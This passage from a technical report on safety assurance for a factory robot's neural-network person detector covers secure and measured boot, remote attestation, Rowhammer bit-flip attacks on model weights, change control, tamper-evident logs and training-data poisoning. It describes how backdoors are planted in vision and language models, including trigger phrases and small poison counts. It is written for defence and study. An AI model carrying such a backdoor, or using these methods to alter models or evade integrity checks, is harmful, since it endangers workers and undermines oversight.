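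Measured boot goes through the same stages, but each stage records a hash of the next one instead of deciding whether to run it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with read-only start-up code, a bootloader and a kernel. The start-up code measures the bootloader before running it, and either signs the measurement or stores it where the bootloader can't alter it. A malicious bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel, but it couldn't erase its own measurement, which would show that it was the wrong bootloader.

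Their example stops at the kernel, although they mention that an application could be the next stage. The robot needs at least two more stages, in which the kernel measures the detection program and the detection program measures the files in the manifest. If the chain stops at the kernel, the measurements will be the same whatever weights the robot is running.

A safety function needs both secure boot and measured boot. With measured boot alone, a robot would start with altered software and report the alteration, but it might hit someone before anyone read the report. Secure boot alone can stop the robot from starting with altered software, but it gives nobody outside the robot evidence that it did so.

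### Reporting the robot's state to a remote verifier

Remote attestation supplies that outside evidence. Birkholz and colleagues set out its architecture in RFC 9334, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They define roles rather than particular machines. In the factory, the main roles might fall as follows:

- The robot is the Attester. It produces Evidence, in this case measurements of its own software that it signs with a key held in its hardware.
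- The manufacturer is the Endorser. It vouches that the key belongs to a genuine robot that measures its software properly, for example by issuing a certificate.
- The manufacturer is also the Reference Value Provider. It supplies the hashes that a correct robot running version 4.0 should report.
- A server is the Verifier. It compares the Evidence with the reference values and issues an Attestation Result.
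- The fleet manager, the program that assigns jobs, is the Relying Party. It reads the result and decides whether the robot may work.

The same roles could apply inside the robot. Birkholz and colleagues describe industrial equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have attested successfully. The safety controller could likewise keep the wheels disabled until the camera's computer had proved that it was running version 4.0. If the camera has its own processor, that processor also needs to produce Evidence. The RFC covers this case as a composite device, in which a lead Attester collects the Evidence from the others and sends it to the Verifier.

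The fleet manager can get the result in two ways. In the passport model, the robot obtains a result from the Verifier and presents it to the fleet manager, perhaps several times. In the background-check model, the fleet manager receives the Evidence and forwards it to the Verifier. The passport model puts less load on the Verifier, but the fleet manager has to decide how old a result it will accept.

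#### Reference values

The Verifier's policy can accept any of several hashes as a reference value, which helps during an upgrade when half the fleet runs version 3.2 and the rest runs 4.0. RFC 9334 gives little guidance on producing reference values. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a later draft that adds detail on them, because the subject was outside the working group's charter when it developed the RFC. A robot maker has to define its own procedure, and the hash of the OMS manifest is a sensible choice for the model.

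#### Freshness

An intruder could record a robot's Evidence before changing the weights and replay it afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this. The robot can add a signed timestamp, if it has a clock that the Verifier trusts. The Verifier can instead send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the robot has to include in the Evidence before signing it. Or a separate service can regularly send a new identifier to every system involved, and the Verifier rejects Evidence that carries an old one.

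All three establish when the robot signed the Evidence, which may be long after it measured the software. Suppose the robot hashes its model at start-up on Monday and stores the result. On Friday the Verifier sends a nonce, and the robot signs Monday's hash together with Friday's nonce. The signature is fresh, but it wouldn't reveal a change made to the model on Wednesday. The RFC makes the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still current when it signs them, so the robot would have to hash the model again when the nonce arrives. Birkholz and colleagues note that the state can still change immediately afterwards.

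### Bad models, stolen keys and wrong references

A manufacturer can sign poisoned weights without knowing it. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, which depend on its training. Its guidance does allow producers to sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test dataset. The signature shows who reported the score and ties it to a particular model, but someone still has to judge whether the test was good.

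A stolen signing key is worse than a single altered robot, because the thief can sign weights that the whole fleet will accept. The manufacturer then has to install a new public key on every robot and make each one reject the old key. Sigstore's certificates expire quickly, which makes a stolen key less useful, but the thief can try to take over the developer's account instead. A public log would let the manufacturer notice a signature it hadn't made, provided that somebody was watching the log, but it wouldn't stop the thief from signing.

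CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the build system and the signing infrastructure. This is true only if these systems are separate. In a small company, one server may train the model, calculate the hashes and hold the key.

A wrong reference value makes the Verifier's result wrong. If an engineer calculates the reference for version 4.0 from a tampered copy, robots running that copy will pass and those running the correct version will fail. An outdated reference is harder to notice. If version 3.2 stays on the accepted list after the upgrade, an attacker can use its genuine signature to reinstall it and bring back whatever fault led the manufacturer to replace it.

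### Alteration in memory after the check

The robot checks files but runs a copy in memory, and the copy can change while the files stay the same. Rowhammer is the best-studied way to change the copy deliberately. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. When a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. A program can therefore alter memory it has no permission to write to.

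Flipping a single bit can make one weight large enough to dominate the rest of the calculation. In the 16-bit floating-point format, changing the top exponent bit of an ordinary weight from 0 to 1 multiplies its value by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768.

#### Attacks that destroy accuracy

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit. They found eight bits they could flip and used four of them against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each bit, they made 50 attempts, moving the model in memory each time, and reported the worst outcome. Flipping one bit that landed in a weight's exponent reduced average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%. Flips in the less significant part of a weight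 had almost no effect.

The researchers found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 and a laptop RTX 3080. ECC prevented the attack on the A6000 but slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory is now a weaker defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same small block of memory, which is more than ECC can correct. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. The attack also gained full control of the host system with ECC on, as three earlier attacks had done with ECC off. An intruder with that control could switch off the robot's integrity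 checks.

The virtual fencing system described earlier treats a period without detections as permission to continue. A crashed graphics card also sends no detections, so a robot built that way might keep driving after the card crashes. The safety controller should instead require a regular signal that the detector is working, and stop the robot when the signal doesn't arrive.

#### Attacks that plant a backdoor

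A detector whose accuracy has collapsed is fairly easy to identify. The robot can run the network every minute on a stored image of a person and stop if the network doesn't detect the person. Backdoors are much harder to find this way, because a model with a backdoor still works on ordinary images.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, planted backdoors through memory faults on three ordinary DDR4 memory chips. Every chip has its own pattern of weak bits, so they mapped these first and designed the backdoor around them. About 90% of the images with the trigger got the label that the attackers had chosen, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. Wang and colleagues then did the same on an Intel desktop chip whose main and graphics processors share memory. Some results from this attack and GPUHammer are:

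| Attack | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | VGG16, 16-bit | 72.22% | 0.08% | No trigger |
| GPUHammer | ResNet50, 16-bit | 80.26% | 0.08% | No trigger |
| BridgeHammer | VGG-16, 8-bit | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| BridgeHammer | ResNet-50, 8-bit | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| BridgeHammer | ResNet-50, 32-bit | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

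The two attacks used different test images, so only the changes within a row are comparable. A self-test with a few hundred images would probably reveal the 11-point drop in the last row, but would be very unlikely to reveal the half-point drop in the 8-bit VGG-16.

A hash detects both kinds of attack because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues tested this defence by hashing the weights in memory just before first use and comparing the result with a stored value. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for their smallest model and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3 mebibytes of weights. At that rate, the 200-megabyte file in the earlier example would take about 1.6 seconds, not the half second assumed there. The check ran only once, so it wouldn't detect later changes to the weights.

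These attacks all require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model. This is realistic on a cloud server that customers share, but less so on a robot that runs only its manufacturer's software. Wang and colleagues' attacker must also be able to pause the program that uses the model, which already requires considerable access. The attacked models were image classifiers, not person detectors, and the team left NVIDIA's Jetson, a family of small computers for robots, to future work. The results show that a correctly signed model can change after the check, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a factory.

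### How long altered weights stay in use

A robot can limit how long it runs altered weights by repeatedly hashing the weights in memory. If it does so every 10 minutes and an attacker alters the weights at a random moment, the altered weights stay active for 5 minutes on average. If 12 people an hour enter the zone in which the robot must stop, an average of one person enters during those 5 minutes, when the stop function depends on an unapproved detector.

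The average number of demands is the hourly rate times the interval in hours, divided by two, which here is 12 × (10/60) ÷ 2 = 1. The actual number varies. If people arrive independently and *m* is the average number who enter during a full interval, the chance that at least one enters before the next check is 1 − (1 − e^−*m*)/*m*. With *m* = 2, the chance is 57%.

| Time between checks | Average time active | Average demands | Chance of at least one |
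|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (start-up only) | 12 hours | 144 | Over 99% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 | 57% |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.02 | 2% |

The first row assumes a robot that runs 24 hours a day and restarts once a day. prEN 50742 requires periodic checks from SRSL2 upwards, and the table shows how the processor load depends on the period. At the speed that Wang and colleagues measured, checking the 200-megabyte file every minute would take less than 3% of one processor's time, and checking it every 10 seconds would take about 16%.

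These figures hold only if the robot hashes the copy of the weights the network is using. A check of the file in storage would succeed every time. The robot also has to stop as soon as a check fails, and the time it takes to stop adds to the exposure.

Assuming that the weights change at a random moment suits an accidental fault better than an attack. An attacker who knows the schedule can alter the weights just after a check and have the full 10 minutes, which doubles the average to two demands. If the change adds a backdoor, the 12 people an hour hardly matter, because none of them is likely to be carrying the trigger. The attacker can bring the trigger into the zone seconds after the change, so even a check every minute would probably come too late.

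## Version control, approval of changes and logs

A hash check can confirm that the robot is running the model its manufacturer approved, but not that the approval was sound. Safety engineers had formal rules for approving software changes before neural networks were used in safety functions. These rules cover who may change the software, what the developers must check afterwards and which records they must keep.

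### How safety standards control a change

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general safety standard, requires configuration management, which means tracking which version of every item belongs to a product. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a template that assessors use to check this. Developers must keep the source code, safety requirements, test plans, test results and development tools under version control. They must prevent unauthorised changes, and document every change request and who authorised it. They must be able to rebuild any earlier baseline (a fixed set of versions that belong together), and must keep master copies of released software for as long as it is in use.

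Suppose the robot keeps stopping for shadows, and an engineer wants it to require five detections in twelve images instead of three. The change would go through these steps:

1. The engineer files a change request that gives the reason.
2. A colleague carries out an impact analysis to find out what else depends on the threshold. At ten images per second, two more detections take at least 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 30 centimetres. The protective distance has to grow by at least that much.
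3. An authorised person accepts or rejects the request.
4. The team makes the change, then tests the changed module and every other module that the analysis identified.
5. The installer checks the integrity of the new version on the robot and confirms that it has completely replaced the old one.

ISO 26262-8, the part of the road-vehicle safety standard on supporting processes, requires manufacturers to be able to identify and reproduce their work products at any time. Authorised people must decide on each change after an impact analysis. ISO 13849-1, the machine-control standard, requires suitable checks after a modification to embedded software for the lower performance levels, and also requires configuration management and a formal impact analysis for the higher levels.

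### Why a controlled process counts as evidence

Unlike a relay, which wears out and fails at a rate engineers can estimate, software fails when it meets a situation that its developers handled wrongly. It will fail again in the same situation until someone corrects it. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, uses the standard term "systematic failure" for this. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate such a failure.

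Developers can't count the mistakes they haven't found, so the standards grade the effort that went into avoiding and finding them. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), the guide to its template, reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. At R1, developers have few or no objective acceptance criteria, as when they test a program from outside and use their judgement. R2 adds objective criteria such as measured test coverage. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The required independence of the assessor also rises with the safety integrity level:

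| Level | Minimum rigour | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | R1 | Another person |
| SIL 2 | R1 | Another person or another department, depending on the case |
| SIL 3 | R2 where available | Another department or another organisation, depending on the case |
| SIL 4 | Highest available | Another organisation |

The inference is that if competent people worked this carefully, and sufficiently independent people checked their work, a dangerous design fault is unlikely to remain. No formula converts R2 into a failure rate. The inference rests on engineering experience with conventional software and on assumptions that usually hold for such software: reviewers can see what a change does, they can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and most changes affect only part of a program, so earlier test results for the other parts remain valid.

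### A change that nobody can read

Now suppose the detector misses people in rain ponchos. The manufacturer adds 500 photographs of ponchos to the training set and retrains the network, which has 25 million weights. Unlike the threshold change, which altered one number with a known meaning, retraining alters nearly all the weights, most of them slightly. Reading them at one per second would take a reviewer about 290 days and wouldn't show whether the new model was safer.

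A smaller model would be quicker to read but hardly easier to understand, because individual weights don't correspond to requirements. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, nobody can work out what each parameter contributes to meeting a requirement, even in a network that developers have deliberately simplified. A draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716, available in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, describes the structure of trained software as "not visible/analysable", so testers can't know what coverage they have achieved and can't compensate with static analysis, the examination of code without running it.

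Impact analysis also loses most of its value, because the change affects the whole network. The engineers wanted to change how the network responds to ponchos, but the same weights also determine how it responds to people who are crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden by a shelf. The old test results for crouching people therefore apply only to the previous model.

Approval depends on test results, but the total number of errors can fall even when a new version introduces a fault. For example, version 4.0 might miss 20 of the 10,000 people in the test images and version 4.1 only 15. If 10 of those 15 are people whom version 4.0 detected, and all 10 are crouching, the manufacturer has introduced a new fault. An approver should ask for the list of people whom only the new version misses.

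Even a complete list describes only the test conditions. TR 5469 allows developers to calculate a statistical confidence interval for the maximum error, provided that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data the system will meet in use. An attacker deliberately makes the two differ. The test images won't include a secret backdoor trigger, and they will include an adversarial pattern only if a tester has added one.

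A defender of the process argument could reply that reviewers don't read compiled programs either. They read the source code and trust the compiler to translate it. On this view, the photographs, labels and training code are the source, training is the compiler, and the weights are the output. The comparison is partly right, because a reviewer can look at all 500 poncho photographs, check the boxes annotators drew and read any changes to the training code. TR 5469 supports this kind of review by calling for configuration control of data throughout the model's life, covering provenance, access rights and measures of quality.

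A competent reviewer can usually predict what a program will do by reading its source code, but nobody can look at 500 photographs and predict what a network will learn from them. The comparison between training data and source code therefore fails. Reviewing the data is worthwhile because it can catch a wrong label or an unauthorised dataset, but it can't replace a review of the resulting behaviour. The comparison also depends on someone being able to repeat the translation from data to network and get the same output.

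### Rebuilding a model

To rebuild version 4.0 of the detector from its inputs, the manufacturer would need at least the following:

| Item | What the record has to identify |
|---|---|
| Data | Every image, and whether it was used for training or testing |
| Labels | The boxes, their corrections and the instructions to annotators |
| Code | Training, image processing and augmentation, which generates altered copies of images |
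| Starting weights | The exact file, if training didn't start from random numbers |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and similar choices |
| Random seeds | The starting values for shuffling images and other random steps |
| Software environment | Versions of libraries, compilers and drivers |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors |

A training program uses random numbers for tasks such as shuffling the images. A seed makes the random-number generator produce the same sequence again, but that isn't always enough to reproduce the result, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums from 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and gets 100 again after the second addition.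 If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. The difference may be tiny after one training step, but each step starts from the result of the previous one, so two runs can end with visibly different weights. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this slows training. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, results may still differ between releases and platforms, even with identical seeds.

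Some inputs may also disappear. A worker who appears in the training images may have a legal right to have them deleted, and a cloud service that suggested the bounding boxes may since have replaced its model. The draft railway amendment discusses the problem of replaced models for development tools in general, and suggests keeping local copies and recording the versions of any models and data that a tool relies on.

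For conventional software, an exact rebuild is a strong check on tampering. An independent team compiles the approved source code and compares hashes, and a mismatch means that the builds differed in some way. When the team retrains a model, a mismatch may mean only that the processor added numbers in another order. The team could compare the behaviour of the two models instead, but this would probably not reveal a backdoor. To allow an exact rebuild, a manufacturer has to make training exactly repeatable from the start and keep suitable hardware available. An exact match would show that the recorded inputs produced the weights, but if someone had poisoned the training images, the rebuilt model would contain the same backdoor.

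The master copies that IEC 61508-3 requires matter more for weights than for ordinary code, because the file may be impossible to recreate.

#### AI bills of materials

Developers can record a model's components in a bill of materials, using the SPDX or CycloneDX format. Both formats began with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Such a list helps a robot maker that buys a detector from a supplier and would otherwise know only its name and version.

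A bill of materials usually isn't enough to rebuild a learned component, because it need not include every seed and setting. Its value also depends on how precisely it identifies each item. An entry such as "Factory images, version 7" is a supplier's declaration, and the supplier could change the images without changing the name. A hash identifies the exact contents of the dataset, but the buyer needs access to the data to check it. Showing that the supplier used that dataset also requires a sound record of the training run.

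### Safety guidance for AI

TR 5469 is the most developed general guidance on AI in safety functions. An annex considers whether each technique in IEC 61508-3 works for AI. It treats impact analysis, re-verification and configuration management as applicable, while static analysis and coding rules are harder to apply to models than to the software libraries that run them. It also includes a model change protocol, in which developers decide in advance which events may trigger a change and how they will respond. For the robot, the protocol might require the full set of detection tests after any retraining and a new hazard analysis after a change of camera.

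A manufacturer should be careful about relying on that annex, because it covers what TR 5469 calls Class I technology, which developers can build and review under existing safety standards. The person detector more plausibly belongs to Class II, which needs methods beyond those standards. Configuration management may therefore apply to AI without providing as much assurance for a detector as for conventional code. TR 5469 also warns that continuous learning undermines verification, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

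TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification on the subject, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, describes requirements for use with existing functional-safety standards. In the proposal for the series, BSI, the British standards body, lists general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. IEC 61508-3 is also under revision, and the draft that went to a vote in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) keeps a separate clause on software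 modification.

For cars, ISO published PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI, in December 2024. It gives datasets their own lifecycle, so developers set requirements for a dataset, check it and maintain it much as they would software. ISO now plans a series of standards on the subject. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* gives 7 October 2026 as the registration date of the first part, which covers definitions and concepts, so requirements from the series are probably years away.

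The railway amendment is the most cautious of these documents. It is intended to clarify how EN 50716 treats AI without adding technical requirements, and much of the new text concerns development tools. For machine learning in the running software, it lists four problems that may not be solvable with existing techniques or those under development: getting sufficiently complete training data, verifying the trained software, confirming that it has learned the right function, and resisting adversarial attacks. It concludes that developers will need to supplement established techniques rather than replace them. The enquiry on the draft closed on 26 June 2026.

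### UN Regulation 156: approval tied to software versions

Road vehicle regulation is a working example of how to tie an approval to particular software. In the EU, an authority must approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156 covers software changes after that approval, and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying, assessing, recording and delivering updates. The authority certifies the system for up to three years at a time. The Regulation also defines an identifier, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. For instance, R157SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

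Suppose a manufacturer retrains the camera model in an approved lane-keeping system. It would have to:

- record the versions of all the relevant software before and after the update, with data for checking their integrity, such as hashes
- assess whether the update affects the approved system or anything else needed for safe driving
- obtain an extension of the approval or a new approval if the change requires one, and then change the R157SWIN
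- confirm that the update is compatible with the cars that will receive it, and protect it against manipulation

An inspector can read the R157SWIN, a software identifier, through the car's diagnostic port. If the car doesn't store the identifier, the manufacturer has to declare the software versions to the authority.

Two cars with the same R157SWIN can run different models, because the identifier stays the same if the manufacturer concludes that retraining doesn't require an extension. The hashes in the manufacturer's register distinguish the models, so an investigator needs the register as well as the car.

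Assessing whether an update affects the approved system is an impact analysis, and it has the same weakness as the one in the poncho example. Regulation 156 can produce good evidence that a car has the software the manufacturer assessed and the authority allowed, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to show that the retrained model resists a misleading pattern on the road. A companion, Regulation 155, covers cybersecurity more broadly.

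### Making a log hard to falsify

All these procedures rely on records that somebody may want to change after an accident. An ordinary log is a file that anyone with enough access can edit.

A hash chain makes edits to a log detectable. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 42 records a higher confirmation threshold. If someone later deletes that entry, entry 43 will come directly after entry 41, but its hash will not match because it was calculated using the hash of entry 42.

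An intruder who controls the robot can get around this by recalculating the hash in entry 43 and every later entry. To prevent that, the robot can regularly send its latest hash to a computer that the intruder doesn't control. Each hash protects all the entries up to that point, because changing any of them would change the hash. If the robot also sends the entries, an investigator can recover what the intruder deleted.

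| Act | Hash chain alone | Hash chain with an hourly copy of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one old entry | Detected | Detected |
| Editing it and recalculating all later hashes | Missed | Detected if the robot had already sent a hash covering it |
| Deleting the newest entries | Missed | Detected if the robot had already sent a hash covering them |
| Changing the weights without creating an entry | Missed | Missed |
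| Installing a bad model through the approved procedure | Logged as an ordinary update | Logged as an ordinary update |

The fourth row covers someone who removes the robot's storage and edits it on another computer, as well as the memory attacks that Wang and colleagues demonstrated. Neither adds a log entry, so the log remains consistent. The manufacturer can detect some of these changes by comparing the log with the robot's measured state. If the last entry gives the hash of version 4.0 and the robot reports a different one, somebody has changed the model without logging it.

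An engineer with a valid account can train a model with a backdoor, submit it for approval and install it, and every log entry will be accurate. The usual defence is separation of duties, in which one person makes a change, another approves it and a third administers the log. An insider then needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

The approver of a change to a model often sees only a test report, perhaps one produced by the engineer who made the change, whereas an approver can read a change to ordinary code and may notice something odd. Separating the duties of engineer and approver then adds little scrutiny. It works better if the approver runs the tests independently on images that the engineer can't see, though even then the tests may not include a backdoor's trigger.

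### Logs of changes and logs of behaviour

The tracing log that EU machinery law requires records changes to a machine's software and configuration. By contrast, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from the German electrical engineering association. These logs must help to identify risks and significant modifications, support monitoring after sale, and help the organisation using the system to supervise it.

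Two draft standards give details on logging. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1 adapts it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public enquiry.

ISO/IEC's draft general standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows logs to contain inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and snapshots of the system's state. Events that may trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, model drift, suspected adversarial attacks and human intervention. The developer chooses which events to log according to risk and must explain the choice in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe how the system handles failures, such as running out of memory for the log.

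CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, connects these records to version control. It describes traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The robot's event log would therefore be much more useful if it recorded the model's hash with each entry, or at least at each start-up. Without the hash, an investigator might have a record that the robot missed a person but no way to tell which weights it was using.

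The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If a laser scanner registers something the size of a person but the camera network detects nobody, the missing detection can count as an event.

| What happens | Machinery tracing log | AI event log |
|---|---|---|
| A technician installs version 4.1 | Recorded | May be recorded as a possible substantial modification |
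| An intruder raises the confirmation threshold | Recorded, if the logging software works | Depends on the chosen events |
| Smoke makes the images unlike the training data | Not recorded | Recorded, if a monitor recognises it |
| A printed pattern hides a person | Not recorded | Recorded only if a monitor notices or the robot saves the images |

The last row shows the main weakness of event logs as evidence about attacks. An "adversarial attack" trigger works only if the robot can detect the attack. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. If a pattern causes the detector to miss something in the aisle and the monitor doesn't catch the error, the log records an empty aisle and no attack.

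Saving every image would avoid this problem, but at ten images per second and 100 kilobytes per image, the robot would produce about 86 gigabytes a day, or 32 terabytes a year if it never stopped. The images would also show employees at work all day, and the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the organisation to identify its privacy and security requirements. A reasonable compromise is to keep the last five minutes of images, about 300 megabytes, and save them permanently when the robot brakes hard, touches something or detects that its sensors disagree. The saved images would then probably include the pattern after a collision, but if no sensor registered a near miss, the robot would overwrite the images of it within five minutes.

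The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 links the retention period for logs to whether the possible harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. When a robot crushes someone's foot, the injury is obvious at once, but its cause may not be. If investigators first suspect the brakes and turn to the detector only months later, they will need the images, the model's hash and an archived copy of that exact model to find out why the robot didn't stop.

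## Poisoning: what records of data and training can show

Suppose the investigators run the archived model and find that it fails to detect anyone carrying a yellow clipboard. The log is complete and the weights match the approved hash, so the fault was already in the model when the manufacturer signed it. The remaining evidence is the records of the training data and the training run, and their usefulness depends on how the model was poisoned.

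### Three ways in

The manufacturer collected 200,000 labelled images, reviewed them, approved the set and stored its hash. It then downloaded published weights and trained them further on these images. Poison could have entered in three ways:

- Someone altered the data after approval, for instance by deleting boxes from files on the training server.
- The data were bad when the manufacturer approved them. An annotator had never drawn boxes around people with yellow clipboards, and the reviewers didn't notice.
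- The data were sound, but the published weights already contained a backdoor, or someone tampered with the training run.

| Record | Data altered after approval | Data bad when approved | Compromised weights or training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approved dataset | Detects it, if someone checks the hash as training starts | Misses it | Misses it |
| Source and annotator of each image | Little help without a hash | Helps find related images once someone suspects a source | No help |
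| Hash of the published weights | No help | No help | Detects a swapped file, but not a file that was bad when published |
| Build provenance of the training run | Shows which dataset went in | No help | Shows the inputs, if nobody tampered with the training server |
| Exact repeat of the training by another team | Detects it, if the team starts from the approved data | Reproduces the poison | Detects a tampered run, but reproduces poison in the starting weights |

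Records help least when the data were already bad at approval, but they can still reduce the work needed once the problem is found. If they show that the annotator who skipped the clipboards labelled 3,000 of the 200,000 images, the manufacturer can recheck only those 3,000.

### What a dataset hash covers

Developers often train the weights they publish on images from the web, so the robot's manufacturer may depend on a web dataset it has never seen. Many of these datasets are only lists of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the domains on such a list expire over time. Anyone can then buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. They called this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users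 see different content.

For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and counted the requests without serving any images. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they trained an image-and-text model with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases. They found no sign that anyone had actually carried out the attack.

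Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning. The maintainer publishes the hash of each image as it was when the dataset was compiled, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets later added such hashes. The check also discards images that have only been resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A manufacturer that stores its own factory photographs avoids this loss, but it still has to make sure that its software checks the hashes. Most of the popular download programs for two older datasets did not check them.

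A hash can't detect the other attack that Carlini and colleagues described, because the data is poisoned before the hash is computed. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and developers train on these rather than on the live site. Editors usually undo malicious changes quickly, but the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before the program reaches it can get the change into the snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. The researchers called this frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles.

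They propose that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply its trusted moderators' corrections before release. This would remove about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

A factory can have the same problem. If its robots send images back for retraining on the first of every month, someone who knows the date can stage misleading scenes the day before. The manufacturer should therefore hold new images for a while and have a second person check the labels before calculating the hash that everyone will rely on.

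### How few examples are enough

Approval records often describe a dataset in percentages, such as "99.9% of images from vetted sources". In a set of 200,000 images, that leaves 200 from unvetted sources. Recent work on language models suggests that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the dataset.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each one contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They trained 72 models in total, counting variations in the amount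 of clean text and three random seeds for each setting.

The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Further training of existing models gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

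These results don't establish how many images would poison a person detector. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and no vision models. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and they didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training that a commercial chatbot receives. Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough for an image-and-text model too, but they used only one size of dataset.

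There is also evidence that detectors can be harder to poison. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of object detectors, reports that existing attacks failed in some cases even with a much larger share of poisoned images. Making a trigger work wherever it appears on an object is harder than attacking a text model with a fixed phrase. A manufacturer shouldn't treat 250 as either a safe limit or a known danger level for its detector. It should record the number of unvetted images, because it will need that number to argue that the detector resists poisoning.

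### Triggers in front of cameras and laser scanners

BadDet+ distinguishes attacks that make a detector mislabel an object from attacks that make it miss the object, which are the dangerous kind for our robot. Several other studies from 2026 describe attacks on perception models that reviewers and testers would have trouble noticing.

*Mirage* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner that represents a scene as a cloud of points. The attacker adds a small group of points next to an object in some training scenes and leaves every label correct. An auditor who checked every labelled box against its scene would find no mistakes, but one who looked at the points might notice the added cluster.

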